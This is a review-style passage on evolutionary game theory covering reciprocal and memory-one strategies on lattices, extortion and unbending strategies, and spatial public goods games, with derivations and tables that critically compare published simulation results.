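Defection is most likely to spread in the first round, before anyone has retaliated. A neighbour who compares incomes at that point will copy the defector with probability 0.98 at b = 1.1 and almost certainly at b = 2. The new defector then gets one profitable round from neighbours who still remember it as a cooperator. Because the probability of copying is already close to its maximum at low b, raising b further hardly increases this risk.

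Vukov and colleagues tested the defence by turning a randomly chosen fraction of the players into unconditional defectors in every generation. Cooperative strategies persisted even at the highest temptation, and the intruders soon went back to cooperating. The test was demanding in that players could change strategy after every interaction, and some would do so before they had a chance to retaliate. However, it began with cooperation already established. Vukov and colleagues left open how the timing of strategy changes affects the outcome from a random start, which they described as a more difficult problem.

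They also varied the number of neighbours, using rings of 10,000 players, each linked to the k nearest others. More than half of all moves were cooperative below a threshold temptation. This threshold fell slowly as k grew, whereas cooperation among unconditional players drops sharply. More neighbours do not weaken retaliation, because a defector whom everybody has recognised earns 0, while each of its neighbours earns k − 1. The threshold probably falls because cooperators with many random partners find it harder to interact mainly with one another in the early rounds.

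### How much forgiveness a lattice allows

Strict tit-for-tat, (1, 0), would prevent cooperation from recovering after a defector reformed. If the defector copies this strategy from a neighbour, each remembers the other's defection, so both keep defecting. Reciprocators therefore need some forgiveness, but forgiveness also lets a persistent defector earn something from them.

Let f be the share of rounds in which each neighbour cooperates with the defector. The defector then earns 4fb per round on average and each neighbour earns 3 + f(1 − b), so the neighbours earn more if

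f < 3/(5b − 1)

In a well-mixed population, a defector earns fb per game and reciprocators earn 1 with one another, so the defector earns less when f < 1/b. For a reactive player facing a constant defector, f equals q.

| Temptation b | Highest f, lone defector on the lattice | Highest f, well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

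The limit is lower on a lattice because a defector competes with the neighbours it exploits, and each exploitation raises its income and lowers theirs. This may be why Vukov and colleagues found less forgiveness than earlier studies of well-mixed populations did. They themselves attribute the difference to lattice players having fixed connections and retaliating harder against neighbours.

Work in the 1990s suggested that lattices favour more forgiving strategies. That result fits players who copy their best-earning neighbour, because an exploited cooperator can copy a more successful cooperator further from the defector, so its own losses matter less. Under noisy imitation, the exploited cooperator may compare itself with the defector instead. Whether a lattice favours more or less forgiving reciprocators therefore depends on how players update their strategies.

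### Adding a player's own last move

A reactive player can't tell whether a partner who defected was exploiting it or retaliating. Vukov (2014), in *Accurate reactions open up the way for more cooperative societies*, gave players memory-one strategies, which distinguish the two, and kept the lattice, payoffs and noise the same. Each strategy's four probabilities varied in steps of 0.01, which allowed more than 100 million strategies.

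| Last round with this neighbour | Average chance of cooperating next, σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | very close to 1 |
| Player cooperated, neighbour defected | very low |
| Player defected, neighbour cooperated | very close to 1 |
| Both defected | rather high, but falling as b rises |

The memory-one players that evolved defected after being exploited, returned to cooperation after exploiting someone else, and often tried cooperating again after mutual defection. Reactive players have a single probability, q, of cooperating after a partner defects, whether or not they defected themselves. Their average q lay between the two values that memory-one players used for these cases. Cooperation among memory-one players was close to 100 percent at every temptation plotted, and higher than among reactive players at almost every temptation and copying error.

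Vukov likens the outcome to generous tit-for-tat. After a successful defection, these players go back to cooperating, whereas win-stay lose-shift players defect again. So if one of two partners defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round while the other retaliates. They can alternate like this for some time, as tit-for-tat players do, until one of them lets a defection pass or both defect at once. After mutual defection, each has a high chance of cooperating, so they can return to mutual cooperation.

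This kind of forgiveness works best when players revise their strategies often, because neighbours punish a defector at first and forgive it later. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.1 after being exploited and 0.6 after mutual defection. Against a player who always defects, it ends up cooperating in 0.6/(1 − 0.1 + 0.6), or 40 percent, of rounds. At b = 2 this is above the limit of 33 percent, so the defector would earn more than its neighbours on average. Immediately after the first exploitation, however, nine neighbours in ten retaliate, and a defector who compares incomes then will usually stop defecting.

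As b rises, only the chance of cooperating after mutual defection changes much. Vukov attributes this to the sucker's payoff, 1 − b, rather than to the temptation itself. At higher b, a player who tries to restore cooperation loses more if the partner keeps defecting. The payoff for successful defection has little influence as long as hardly anybody defects.

The simulations reached the same final state when every player began as a constant defector. Unlike the defectors in Szabó and Tőke's model, these players could escape defection because copying errors kept producing slightly different strategies, and the higher-earning ones spread. Errors alone would not explain why cooperation lasts, because above the critical temptation, unconditional cooperators who appeared by mutation would soon die out.

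### Inaccurate copying

High cooperation depends on accurate copying. Vukov ran the model with copying errors of σ = 0.005, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. As the temptation to defect rose, cooperation barely declined at the two lower values but fell considerably at the two higher ones, for both reactive and memory-one players. At the largest errors, even players who always defected appeared, but others could still recognise and resist them, so clusters of cooperators kept forming and changing shape.

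Cooperation is most vulnerable to copying errors in the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Players use this probability far more often than the other three, and it works well only if it is almost exactly 1. Since it cannot exceed 1, errors in copying a perfect player can only lower it. If copies that would exceed 1 stay at 1, the average loss from a single copy is 0.4σ, or 0.002 at σ = 0.005 and 0.02 at σ = 0.05. Two partners cooperate for about 250 rounds before one defects if their probability is 0.998, but for only about 25 rounds if it is 0.98.

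Selection works against this decay by removing players who defect without cause. In the stationary state at b = 1.5, the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation clustered tightly near 1, while the probabilities of cooperating after the other three outcomes varied widely. An unsuitable response to mutual defection can survive for a long time in a population where mutual defection is rare.

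Vukov warns that "overthinking" may harm cooperation in a noisy environment, where decisions do not always match intentions. His simulations support only part of this warning. They varied the copying error, kept the imitation noise at K = 0.4, and included no separate action error. Even at the highest copying errors, memory-one players mostly cooperated more than reactive ones, so the extra memory still helped. Copying errors are also a gentler test than action errors in one respect. Selection can eliminate a badly copied strategy, but if everyone sometimes makes the wrong move, no player has a more accurate strategy to copy.

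### How far "any temptation value" extends

Vukov's abstract reports high cooperation "for any temptation value", but his plots end at b = 2. That is far above the limit for cooperation among unconditional players, yet it corresponds to a cost-to-benefit ratio of only 0.5. The donation game remains a prisoner's dilemma at every larger b, so the plots omit half of the possible range, from 0.5 to 1.

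A year earlier, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, had also given players on a 100 by 100 lattice a p and a q, with four neighbours and K = 0.5. They varied the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from being exploited (P − S) separately. When both equal 1, the payoffs are those of the normalised donation game at b = 2, and cooperation was almost complete.

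Defectors gained ground at first, and the average p and q both fell. Then a few clusters of players with high p and very low q began to grow, and they spread back across the lattice over several hundred generations. The low q contrasts with Vukov's plots, where the reactive players' average q stays above 0.3 up to b = 2. Copying errors may account for the difference. Miyaji and colleagues' players copy strategies without error, so once players with p near 1 have taken over, there are few accidental defections to forgive.

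Miyaji and colleagues also raised T − R above 1 and found that cooperation began to decline only above 1.8, and then slowly. If P − S rose by the same amount, 1.8 corresponds to the donation game at b = 2.8, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.64. In that case, cooperation survives well beyond the range of Vukov's plots.

The nearly flat curve between b = 1 and 2 is unlikely to continue unchanged to b = 20, because players have to forgive less as b rises, though this doesn't imply a sudden collapse. Above b = 3, one forgiving neighbour is enough for a lone defector to earn more than any of the players around it. At b = 20, the limit on forgiveness is cooperating with a persistent defector in 3 percent of rounds. Reactive players with q = 0.03 are close to strict tit-for-tat and recover slowly from mistakes. With p = 0.99, they would cooperate with one another in only 75 percent of rounds,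 compared with 97 percent at q = 0.33. Memory-one players might do better, since they can separate retaliation from forgiveness.

Miyaji and colleagues applied the same strategies to the snowdrift game, where a lattice often harms unconditional cooperators. They focused on versions where T + S exceeds 2R, so that partners who take turns exploiting each other earn more than partners who always cooperate. At T = 2 and S = 1, players who move independently of one another do best when 75 percent of moves are cooperative, which earns them 1.125 per game. The simulated players with memory earned close to this maximum, and more than the 1 they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perfect turn-taking would have earned them 1.5, so they were not taking turns in an orderly way.

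### Whether this is a repeated game

Vukov and colleagues wrote in 2011 that cooperation survives in their model "even in the absence of repeated interactions". This is misleading, because each player meets the same four neighbours throughout, remembers their last moves and responds to them. These are the conditions for direct reciprocity, which is what Miyaji and colleagues call this mechanism in their title.

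In 2014 Vukov explained more carefully that the interactions are repeated in the sense that the partners stay the same. The game is not iterated in the usual sense, he said, because players may revise their strategies after each interaction, without first playing a long series of rounds. The model therefore differs from the usual repeated game in how often players learn. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume that players revise their strategies only after a long period of repeated play.

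The timing affects the result because it determines which incomes players compare. In the lone-defector example, the defector gains 4b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Players who compare only the latest incomes no longer see that gain once retaliation has begun. If they added up all incomes since the defector appeared, the neighbours would need more than (5b − 1)/3 rounds to overtake it, which means more than 3 rounds at b = 2 and more than 33 at b = 20. "Whatever b is" therefore holds when players compare only the latest round, or when the game is so long that the first gain becomes negligible. If players add up incomes over a shorter game, the result depends on the temptation b.

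In models where players have fixed moves, a long memory of payoffs protects cooperators from a newcomer's brief success. Reciprocators already end that success by retaliating, so a long memory would instead help the defector by preserving its first gain.

### Hubs that can retaliate

In 2012 Vukov et al. moved their reactive players to scale-free networks and found that cooperation thrived there too. Well-connected players, or hubs, could lead the rest of the population and turn defectors into cooperators. Cooperation persisted even when each link a player maintained lowered that player's payoff. Such deductions are known to weaken the advantage of hubs among unconditional players.

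Retaliation helps hubs because they have many neighbours who could exploit them. In the normalised donation game at b = 2, an unconditional cooperator with 50 neighbours, half of them defectors, gains 25 from the cooperators and loses 25 to the defectors. A hub that retaliates avoids the loss and keeps the 25. If every game also subtracts 0.5 from each player's payoff, the hub ends with 0, while a defector with two links whose neighbours both retaliate ends with −1. The defector therefore still has a reason to copy the hub.

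The effect was strongest when the main difficulty was the prospect of being exploited, which Vukov et al. call fear, because fear encourages retaliation. This fits Vukov's later explanation of why forgiveness declines on the lattice. Miyaji and colleagues' results are less clear on this point, since q in their simulations approached zero as the gain from exploiting others increased. The normalised donation game cannot separate the two motives, because the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from being exploited are both b − 1.

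### Separate treatment without a reactive rule

Players in all these models can treat each neighbour separately and respond to what that neighbour did, which unconditional players cannot do. *Adoption of simultaneous different strategies against different opponents enhances cooperation* (2009) had already tested separate treatment without reactive strategies, on a square lattice and a ring. Each player has a separate move for each neighbour and, when updating, replaces the move that earns the least. Cooperation dominated, and some survived even when the temptation to defect was huge. A move that earns little is often cooperation with a defector, so the update rule tends to produce retaliation without reducing the retaliating player's payoff.

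Su et al. (2016), in *Interactive diversity promotes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, extended the idea to other networks with a different rule. To decide how to treat one neighbour, a player picks a neighbour at random, possibly the same one. If the neighbour it picks earned more, the player may copy the move that neighbour made towards it. With four neighbours, the player picks the same one a quarter of the time and may then do to that neighbour what the neighbour has just done to it, which amounts to occasional tit-for-tat. Su et al. stress that their players do not recognise one another from past interactions, but concede that players need to remember how they treat each neighbour.

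Letting players treat each neighbour separately raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in well-mixed populations and on lattices and random networks. In densely connected populations, where unconditional cooperators usually fail, considerable cooperation remained at temptations of 1.03 to 1.10. Su et al. also studied a small network of two hubs with some shared neighbours. At a temptation of 1.9, cooperators died out if players had to make the same move towards every partner, but cooperation survived if they could make different moves towards different partners. Players at the edge of a cooperative cluster could then cooperate with those inside and defect against those outside.

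On scale-free networks with a mild dilemma, letting players treat each neighbour separately reduced cooperation. A hub that defects against everyone eventually ruins its own payoff, but one that defects against only some neighbours still earns well from mutual cooperation with others. It therefore remains more successful than the players around it, and its defections persist. Vukov et al. found that hubs led their neighbours towards cooperation, but the ability to treat neighbours differently is not enough to produce that result, which also depends on whether hubs use it to respond to defection.

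According to *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), high cooperation can also evolve without spatial structure, kinship or explicit reciprocity if players recognise opponents consistently over several encounters and their willingness to cooperate depends on the opponent's appearance or behaviour. Some of the cooperation in the 2011 model may therefore come from telling neighbours apart, and some from reacting to their moves. Comparing reactive players with unconditional ones cannot separate these two effects, because it changes both at once.

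## Extortion and its opponents on lattices, from 2014

Players who remember their neighbours' moves can use that memory to exploit as well as to retaliate. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a class of memory-one strategies that let one player fix the relation between both players' payoffs, whatever the other does. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) examined how these strategies fare in well-mixed populations, and physicists put them on lattices in 2014.

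### How extortion works

When player I uses a zero-determinant strategy, the long-run average payoffs of the two players satisfy

αP_I + βP_II + γ = 0

where player I's strategy determines the constants α, β and γ. (The name comes from the determinants in Press and Dyson's proof.) An extortion strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that enforces

P_I − P = χ(P_II − P), with χ > 1

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. In the donation game P is zero, so an extortioner with χ = 1.5 earns one and a half times as much as its partner.

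The simplest extortioners are reactive players who never forgive a defection (q = 0) and sometimes defect against a partner who has just cooperated (p < 1). If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share py. The extortioner then earns y(b − cp) per round and the partner earns y(bp − c), so

χ = (b − cp)/(bp − c)

The partner's behaviour, y, cancels out. When the partner cooperates more, its own payoff rises, but the extortioner's rises χ times as much. With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, a player who cooperates nine times for every eleven times its partner does has an extortion factor of 1.5.

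The table gives the average payoff per round to the player in each row, for b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and χ = 1.5.

| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c = 1 | −c = −0.5 | (b² − c²)/(bχ + c) = 0.73 |
| Defector | b = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | χ(b² − c²)/(bχ + c) = 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because once both have defected, neither cooperates again. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion therefore can't last in a well-mixed population unless it is very small, since extortioners meet each other more often as they spread. Extortioners can still help other strategies replace defectors. Extortioners and defectors earn the same from each other, so extortioners can spread among defectors by chance, and win-stay lose-shift players can then displace the extortioners.

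### Extortioners among cooperators and defectors

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, put these three strategies on a square lattice with four neighbours per player, using the normalised donation game. Players receive the long-run averages from the payoff matrix instead of playing round by round. Only the extortioners have memory, and it affects the model only through these averages.

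Under noisy imitation, extortioners did not help cooperation. When temptation was low enough for cooperators to survive among defectors, the extortioners died out. At higher temptations the cooperators died out, leaving extortioners and defectors who all earned zero. Which of the two survived was then a matter of chance, but it was usually the defectors because they had taken more sites from the cooperators.

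Under myopic best response, cooperators vanished at b = 1.09 when there were no extortioners, but persisted up to b = 2, the highest temptation simulated, when extortioners were present. Results on a scale-free network were similar.

With only cooperators and defectors, the lattice has no effect under this rule, and the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + exp(4c/K)). At the noise level Szolnoki and Perc used, K = 0.05, this share is 31 percent at b = 1.01, 1.8 percent at 1.05 and 0.07 percent at 1.09. Because the decline is smooth, 1.09 is not a critical temptation of the usual kind, and more noise would move the point at which cooperators seem to disappear. Extortioners therefore give players a reason to cooperate where there was none, rather than rescuing clusters that would otherwise collapse.

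That reason depends on how many extortioners a player has as neighbours. Compared with defecting, cooperating costs c with each cooperator or defector, but it brings in a positive payoff with each extortioner. If n of the four neighbours are extortioners, cooperation is better than defection when

n(b² − c²)/(bχ + c) > c(4 − n)

At χ = 1.5 this takes one extortioner at b = 1.2, two at b = 1.5 and three at b = 2.

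Szolnoki and Perc describe a cycle in which cooperation, defection and extortion all survive. In a region of defectors everyone earns nothing, including a player who switches to extortion, so extortioners drift in by chance. Where several gather, cooperation becomes worthwhile. At b = 1.5, a player with four extortioners around it earns 2.91 by cooperating and zero by defecting or extorting. Szolnoki and Perc therefore liken the extortioners to a Trojan horse that brings cooperators into the defectors' territory. Without defectors, cooperators and extortioners would settle into a checkerboard, as each does well next to the other. But an extortioner with four cooperating neighbours earns 4.36, and could earn 6 by defecting. Once it defects, each nearby cooperator keeps cooperating beside one or two defectors but stops when a third appears. The area then returns to defection, and extortioners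 drift in again.

The checkerboard could not last under imitation, because a cooperator earning 2.91 would copy neighbours earning 4.36, even though it would then earn less. Extortion leaves its victim better off than defection would, but always worse off than the extortioner. Cooperating with an extortioner therefore appeals to players who compare their own options, but not to those who compare their earnings with their neighbours'.

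### Harsher extortion and other update rules

Extortioners can still help cooperators survive when players imitate their neighbours. *Extortion provides alternative routes to the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xu, Rong and colleagues, 2017) used the copying rule from Hauert's snowdrift simulations, under which players never copy a neighbour who earned less. With an extortion factor of χ = 1.5, cooperators died out near a temptation of b = 1.075, as they would without extortioners. At χ = 5, they survived at every temptation between 1 and 2, and defectors disappeared above b = 1.1. At b = 1.4, χ had to exceed about 2.57 for cooperators to survive.

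Harsher extortion helps because mild extortioners spread too slowly. At b = 1.4, a defector earns 1.4 from a cooperator, while an extortioner earns 1.08 at χ = 1.5 and 1.22 at χ = 5. Extortioners with χ = 5 can surround a group of cooperators before defectors reach it. They keep earning from the cooperators inside, while the defectors outside earn nothing and decline in number. Once the defectors are gone, raising χ further only harms the cooperators.

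Szolnoki and Perc had reported that extortioners die out under imitation at every value of χ. They used a different copying rule, but that may not fully explain the different result, because *Influence of diverse timescales on the evolution of cooperation* describes similar alliances of cooperators and extortioners under noisy imitation on two connected lattices.

In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, Wu and Rong (2014) used a rule under which players tend to switch to another strategy at random when their income falls below an aspiration level, without comparing strategies. With only cooperators and defectors, cooperators stayed below half at every aspiration level examined when players updated one at a time, but could reach 100 percent at b = 1.1 when players updated simultaneously. With extortioners (χ = 1.5) added, moderate aspirations favoured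 cooperation under both kinds of timing. At b = 1.6, cooperators were the most common type as long as players aspired to no more than 0.5 per game. At this temptation, a cooperator earns 0.73 against an extortioner and the extortioner earns 1.1, so both are satisfied. Pairs made up of defectors or extortioners earn nothing and keep changing strategy.

### Adding tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift

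In all these models, only extortioners have memory. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) added tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift to the same three strategies.

Under noisy imitation, extortioners and unconditional cooperators then died out at every temptation. Win-stay lose-shift players filled the whole lattice until the temptation b reached just under 1.74, where defectors began to coexist with them. From about b = 1.741, three strategies displaced one another in a cycle. Win-stay lose-shift players displaced tit-for-tat players, who displaced defectors, who displaced win-stay lose-shift players. Conditional cooperators therefore survived without help from extortioners at temptations far above the limit for unconditional cooperators.

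Under myopic best response, win-stay lose-shift players again dominated at lower temptations, but above a threshold all five strategies coexisted. The payoffs explain how defectors get in. A win-stay lose-shift player with four neighbours of its own kind earns 4, and would earn 2b by defecting. If m of the neighbours already defect and the rest play win-stay lose-shift, defection is the better choice when

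b > 2 − m/4

Noise occasionally produces a defector, and at b = 1.8 one defector is enough to make defection attractive to its neighbors. Extortioners and tit-for-tat players then drift into the patches of defectors, and unconditional cooperators follow.

Szolnoki and Perc therefore call defection and extortion catalysts of unconditional cooperation. The chain of invasions does produce more unconditional cooperators, but the description is misleading about behaviour because cooperative acts become less common. Before the defectors arrived, the lattice was full of win-stay lose-shift players who cooperated with one another nearly all the time.

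The payoff matrix in this study also gives win-stay lose-shift players the same income as the extortioners they meet. The extortioner should earn χ times as much by the definition of extortion, and does in Hilbe and colleagues' matrix. The discrepancy probably matters little, because extortioners died out under imitation and changing χ hardly affected the results under best response.

### Players who make extortion unprofitable

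Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners beat every opponent but earned less than the generous partners, because the volunteers refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners.

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for strategies with this effect and called them unbending. Against an unbending player, an extortioner earns less the higher it sets χ, so it does best by letting χ approach 1, where it plays tit-for-tat and both players earn the same. The table gives an extortioner's income against one such strategy, generous tit-for-tat, at b = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

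| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's chance of returning cooperation | Income from an unconditional cooperator | Income from generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | nearly 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

An extortioner must defect more often to raise χ. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, but a generous tit-for-tat player retaliates against two-thirds of defections, and the extortioner never forgives the retaliation. Against this player, the extortioner loses more from reduced cooperation than it gains from exploitation. A reactive player with p = 1 is unbending if it forgives some defections but less than 1/b of them on the normalised scale. The same limit keeps defectors from outearning reciprocators in a well-mixed population. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only if T + S < 2P, according to Chen and Fu, and no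 donation game meets that condition.

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, tested one such strategy, the unbending PSO Gambler, on a 10 by 10 lattice with four neighbours per player. They used death-birth updating, very weak selection (β = 0.001), rare mutations and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. PSO Gambler is named after the particle swarm optimisation algorithm that produced it. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its partner, 52 percent of the time after being exploited and 12 percent of the time after mutual defection.

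At χ = 4, an extortioner earns 3.86 per round from an unconditional cooperator but only 1.88 from a PSO Gambler. The PSO Gambler also earns less from the extortioner than the unconditional cooperator does, 1.22 compared with 1.71. Resisting extortion is still an evolutionary advantage because a strategy's success also depends on how little its rivals earn. In the formula for this lattice, a player's own income from a rival has a weight of 23 and the rival's income from the player has a weight of −13, so the PSO Gambler's loss of 0.49 matters less than the extortioner's loss of 1.98.

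Because mutations are rare, nearly all players on the lattice use the same strategy at any given time. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the share of time that each strategy is in the majority.

| Extortion factor χ | Unconditional cooperators | Extortioners | PSO Gamblers | Extortioners without PSO Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 39.7% | 20.6% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 35.6% | 25.2% | 39.2% | 44.3% |
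| Without limit | 33.3% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 50.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that extortioners can reach a share of one half when they face only unconditional cooperators, but stay below a third when PSO Gamblers are present. Part of this drop comes from adding a third strategy, because chance alone would give each of two strategies a half and each of three a third. Relative to these chance levels, the highest share of extortioners falls by about a sixth. The differences are also small because selection is weak. At χ = 4, a single PSO Gambler has a 1.24 percent probability of taking over a lattice of extortioners, compared with 1.16 percent for an unconditional cooperator and 1 percent by chance.

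Chen and colleagues left out unconditional defectors and kept the temptation fixed, so their results do not show how cooperation changes as temptation rises. At the same payoffs, their formula gives a single defector a 1.19 percent probability of taking over a lattice of unconditional cooperators and a 0.73 percent probability of taking over a lattice of PSO Gamblers. PSO Gamblers cooperate with a persistent defector in about one round in five, so the behavior that makes extortion unprofitable also protects them from defection.

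The players that Vukov and colleagues studied in 2011 could also have evolved into extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues showed that every reactive strategy in the donation game is a zero-determinant strategy, and that the extortioners among them have q = 0 and p between c/b and 1. Evolution on the 2011 lattice led instead to forgiving players with p near 1, who are unbending as long as q is below 1/b. Extortioners thus appear to matter most to cooperation on lattices in models without players who can retaliate.

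## Public goods games, with and without memory

In all the games so far, a player could respond to one neighbour without affecting anyone else. Group defence, health insurance and public transport are different, because many people pay for something that everyone uses. The public goods game models such cases. In a group of G players, each cooperator pays one unit into a common pot and each defector pays nothing. The pot then grows by the multiplication factor r, and all G players share it equally. If g of them contribute, the payoffs are

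cooperator: rg/G − 1

defector: rg/G

A contributor gets back r/G of its own unit, so contributing lowers its payoff by 1 − r/G. When r is between 1 and G, each player does better by not contributing, but everyone earns more if all contribute (r − 1 each) than if nobody does (0). Lowering r increases the loss from contributing and reduces the gain from cooperation, so a low r corresponds to a high temptation to defect.

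The two scales convert into each other. In a group of contributors everyone earns r − 1, and a single defector among contributors earns r(G − 1)/G. Setting the reward for mutual cooperation to 1 gives a temptation of

b = r(G − 1) / [G(r − 1)]

Wang and Szolnoki point out in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) that this game can be read as a sum of prisoner's dilemmas between group members. With the temptation above, each is the normalised donation game. For groups of five, the conversion is as follows.

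| Multiplication factor r | Net cost of contributing one unit | Equivalent temptation b |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| 1.05 | 0.79 | 16.8 |

### Overlapping groups on the lattice

On a square lattice with four neighbours, each player forms a group of five with its neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on them. A cooperator therefore contributes to five pots. These groups connect it with 12 other players. It shares two groups with each of its four neighbours and each of the four diagonal players, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line.

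In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) simplified this arrangement by counting only the income each player gets from the group centred on it. They used noisy imitation with K = 0.1 and a small cost for changing strategy. Unconditional cooperators died out when r fell below 4.526. At that value, a contributor still gets back about 91 percent of the unit it puts in, which is equivalent to a temptation of only 1.03. As in the pairwise game, the last cooperators lived in small wandering colonies. Pair approximation badly underestimated the critical value, at 2.694.

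When players add up their income from all five groups, cooperators survive down to r = 3.748 at K = 0.5, which corresponds to a temptation of 1.09. The noise is effectively the same in both cases because these players add up five incomes instead of one. Szabó and Hauert expected their simplification to change the dynamics only slightly, but the overlapping groups probably explain much of this difference. In both cases, cooperation without memory survives only where players lose little by contributing.

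Noise affects group games differently from pairwise games. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) compared the two on the same lattices in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. In pairwise games on the square lattice, the minimum r at which cooperators survived was lowest at moderate noise. In groups of five, this critical r kept falling as the noise approached zero. The honeycomb lattice and random regular graphs showed the same difference between pairs and groups. On the triangular lattice, cooperators did best at low noise in both.

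Szolnoki and colleagues explain this by pointing to triangles of linked players, which help cooperators at low noise. The square lattice has no triangles, but two unlinked neighbours of the same player still meet in that player's group, so shared membership has the same effect as a link between them. Larger groups also allowed some cooperators to survive at a lower r/G, although eliminating all defectors required a slightly higher r/G.

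### The option of not taking part

Szabó and Hauert also let players stay out of the game as loners, who receive a small fixed income (1 in the simulations). If k players take part, a contributor gets back r/k of its unit. At r = 3, a contributor therefore loses 0.4 on its own unit in a group of five but gains 0.5 in a group of two.

This leads to a cycle. Defectors exploit cooperators when cooperators are common. Once defectors are common, staying out gives a higher payoff than taking part. When most players stay out, the remaining groups are small, and cooperation becomes advantageous again. On the lattice, the three strategies replace one another in travelling waves.

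Cooperators, defectors and loners coexisted when r was between 2 and 4.60. Without loners, defectors would have taken over the lattice at nearly all of these values. Below r = 2, even a full group of cooperators earns less than a loner, so only loners remain. Above 4.60, the loners die out and cooperators survive on their own. The option of staying out raises the highest temptation at which cooperators survive from 1.03 to 1.6, even though the players have no memory. Because the lower limit on r equals 1 plus the loner's income, a smaller income should let cooperators survive at a lower r. Szabó and Hauert stress, however, that this option does not make cooperation stable, since defectors keep returning.

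*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) describes an experiment in which 90 students at Wenzhou University played repeated public goods games in groups of five and could choose not to take part. Cooperators, defectors and loners coexisted in this experiment too. But the students could respond to earlier rounds, so the result is not clear evidence for a cycle without memory.

### Exact thresholds under weak selection

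Under weak selection, cooperation is considered favored in group games, as in pairwise ones, if a lone cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. For a well-mixed population, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, give the condition r > G(N − 1)/(N − G), where r is the multiplication factor and G is the group size. With groups of five, the threshold is 5.21 in a population of 100 and approaches 5 in a very large one. Above it, players get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so there is no dilemma left. Wang, Liu and colleagues also let the multiplication factor vary with the number of contributors, and found that only its value in a group where everyone contributes affects the condition.

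On a lattice, the threshold depends on the update rule. Wang and colleagues collect the exact formulas in their review of spatial reciprocity, and Wang and Szolnoki work out the values for large square lattices.

| Update rule | Critical r, groups of 5 | Equivalent temptation | Critical r, groups of 9 | Equivalent temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 3.57 | 1.11 | 5.79 | 1.07 |
| Imitation, own strategy included | 3.95 | 1.07 | 6.23 | 1.06 |
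| Birth-death | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The values for groups of five follow from random walks on the lattice. Let s₀ be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let sₙ be the chance that a walk of n random steps from that player ends at a cooperator. The player's average income from its five groups is

(r/25 − 1)s₀ + (8r/25)s₁ + (16r/25)s₂

On a large lattice with rare mutations, the difference sₙ − sₙ₊₁ is proportional to the chance that a random walk of n steps ends where it began. This chance is 1 for zero steps, 0 for one, 1/4 for two and 0 for three.

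Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes for an empty site with players two steps away, so it must earn more than they do. The relevant differences are s₀ − s₂, s₁ − s₃ and s₂ − s₄, which are in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/4. Putting them into the income formula gives

r/25 − 1 + 2r/25 + 4r/25 > 0

or r > 25/7, which is about 3.57. Under birth-death updating, the cooperator competes with its direct neighbours. The differences are then in the ratio 1 : 0 : 1/4, and the condition becomes r/5 − 1 > 0. As in the pairwise game, clustering then gives no advantage. Pairwise comparison leads to the same condition.

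In groups of nine, triangles lower the death-birth threshold from 7.36 to 5.79. The table also shows that cooperation survives less temptation in group games than in pairwise games on the same lattice. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, the temptation limit is 1.11 for groups of five and 1.33 for pairs.

Wang and Szolnoki also made players reluctant to change strategy. This had helped cooperation in some of the lattice models of payoff memory, but it harmed cooperation under weak selection. Giving a player's own strategy about seven times its usual weight raises the threshold under imitation from 3.95 to 4.61. Reluctant players are slow to form large clusters, so defectors still find cooperators nearby.

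Other networks can support cooperation at much lower multiplication factors. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, calculated a threshold of r = 4 for a large star, in which many outer players are linked only to a central hub. Each outer player belongs to a group of two with the hub and to the hub's large group. Under death-birth updating, the outer players compete with one another to replace the hub. A contributor gives 1 to each group and gets r/2 back from the group of two. The return from the large group goes equally to all competitors, so it gives none of them an advantage. A contributor therefore has an advantage if r/2 > 2, or r > 4.

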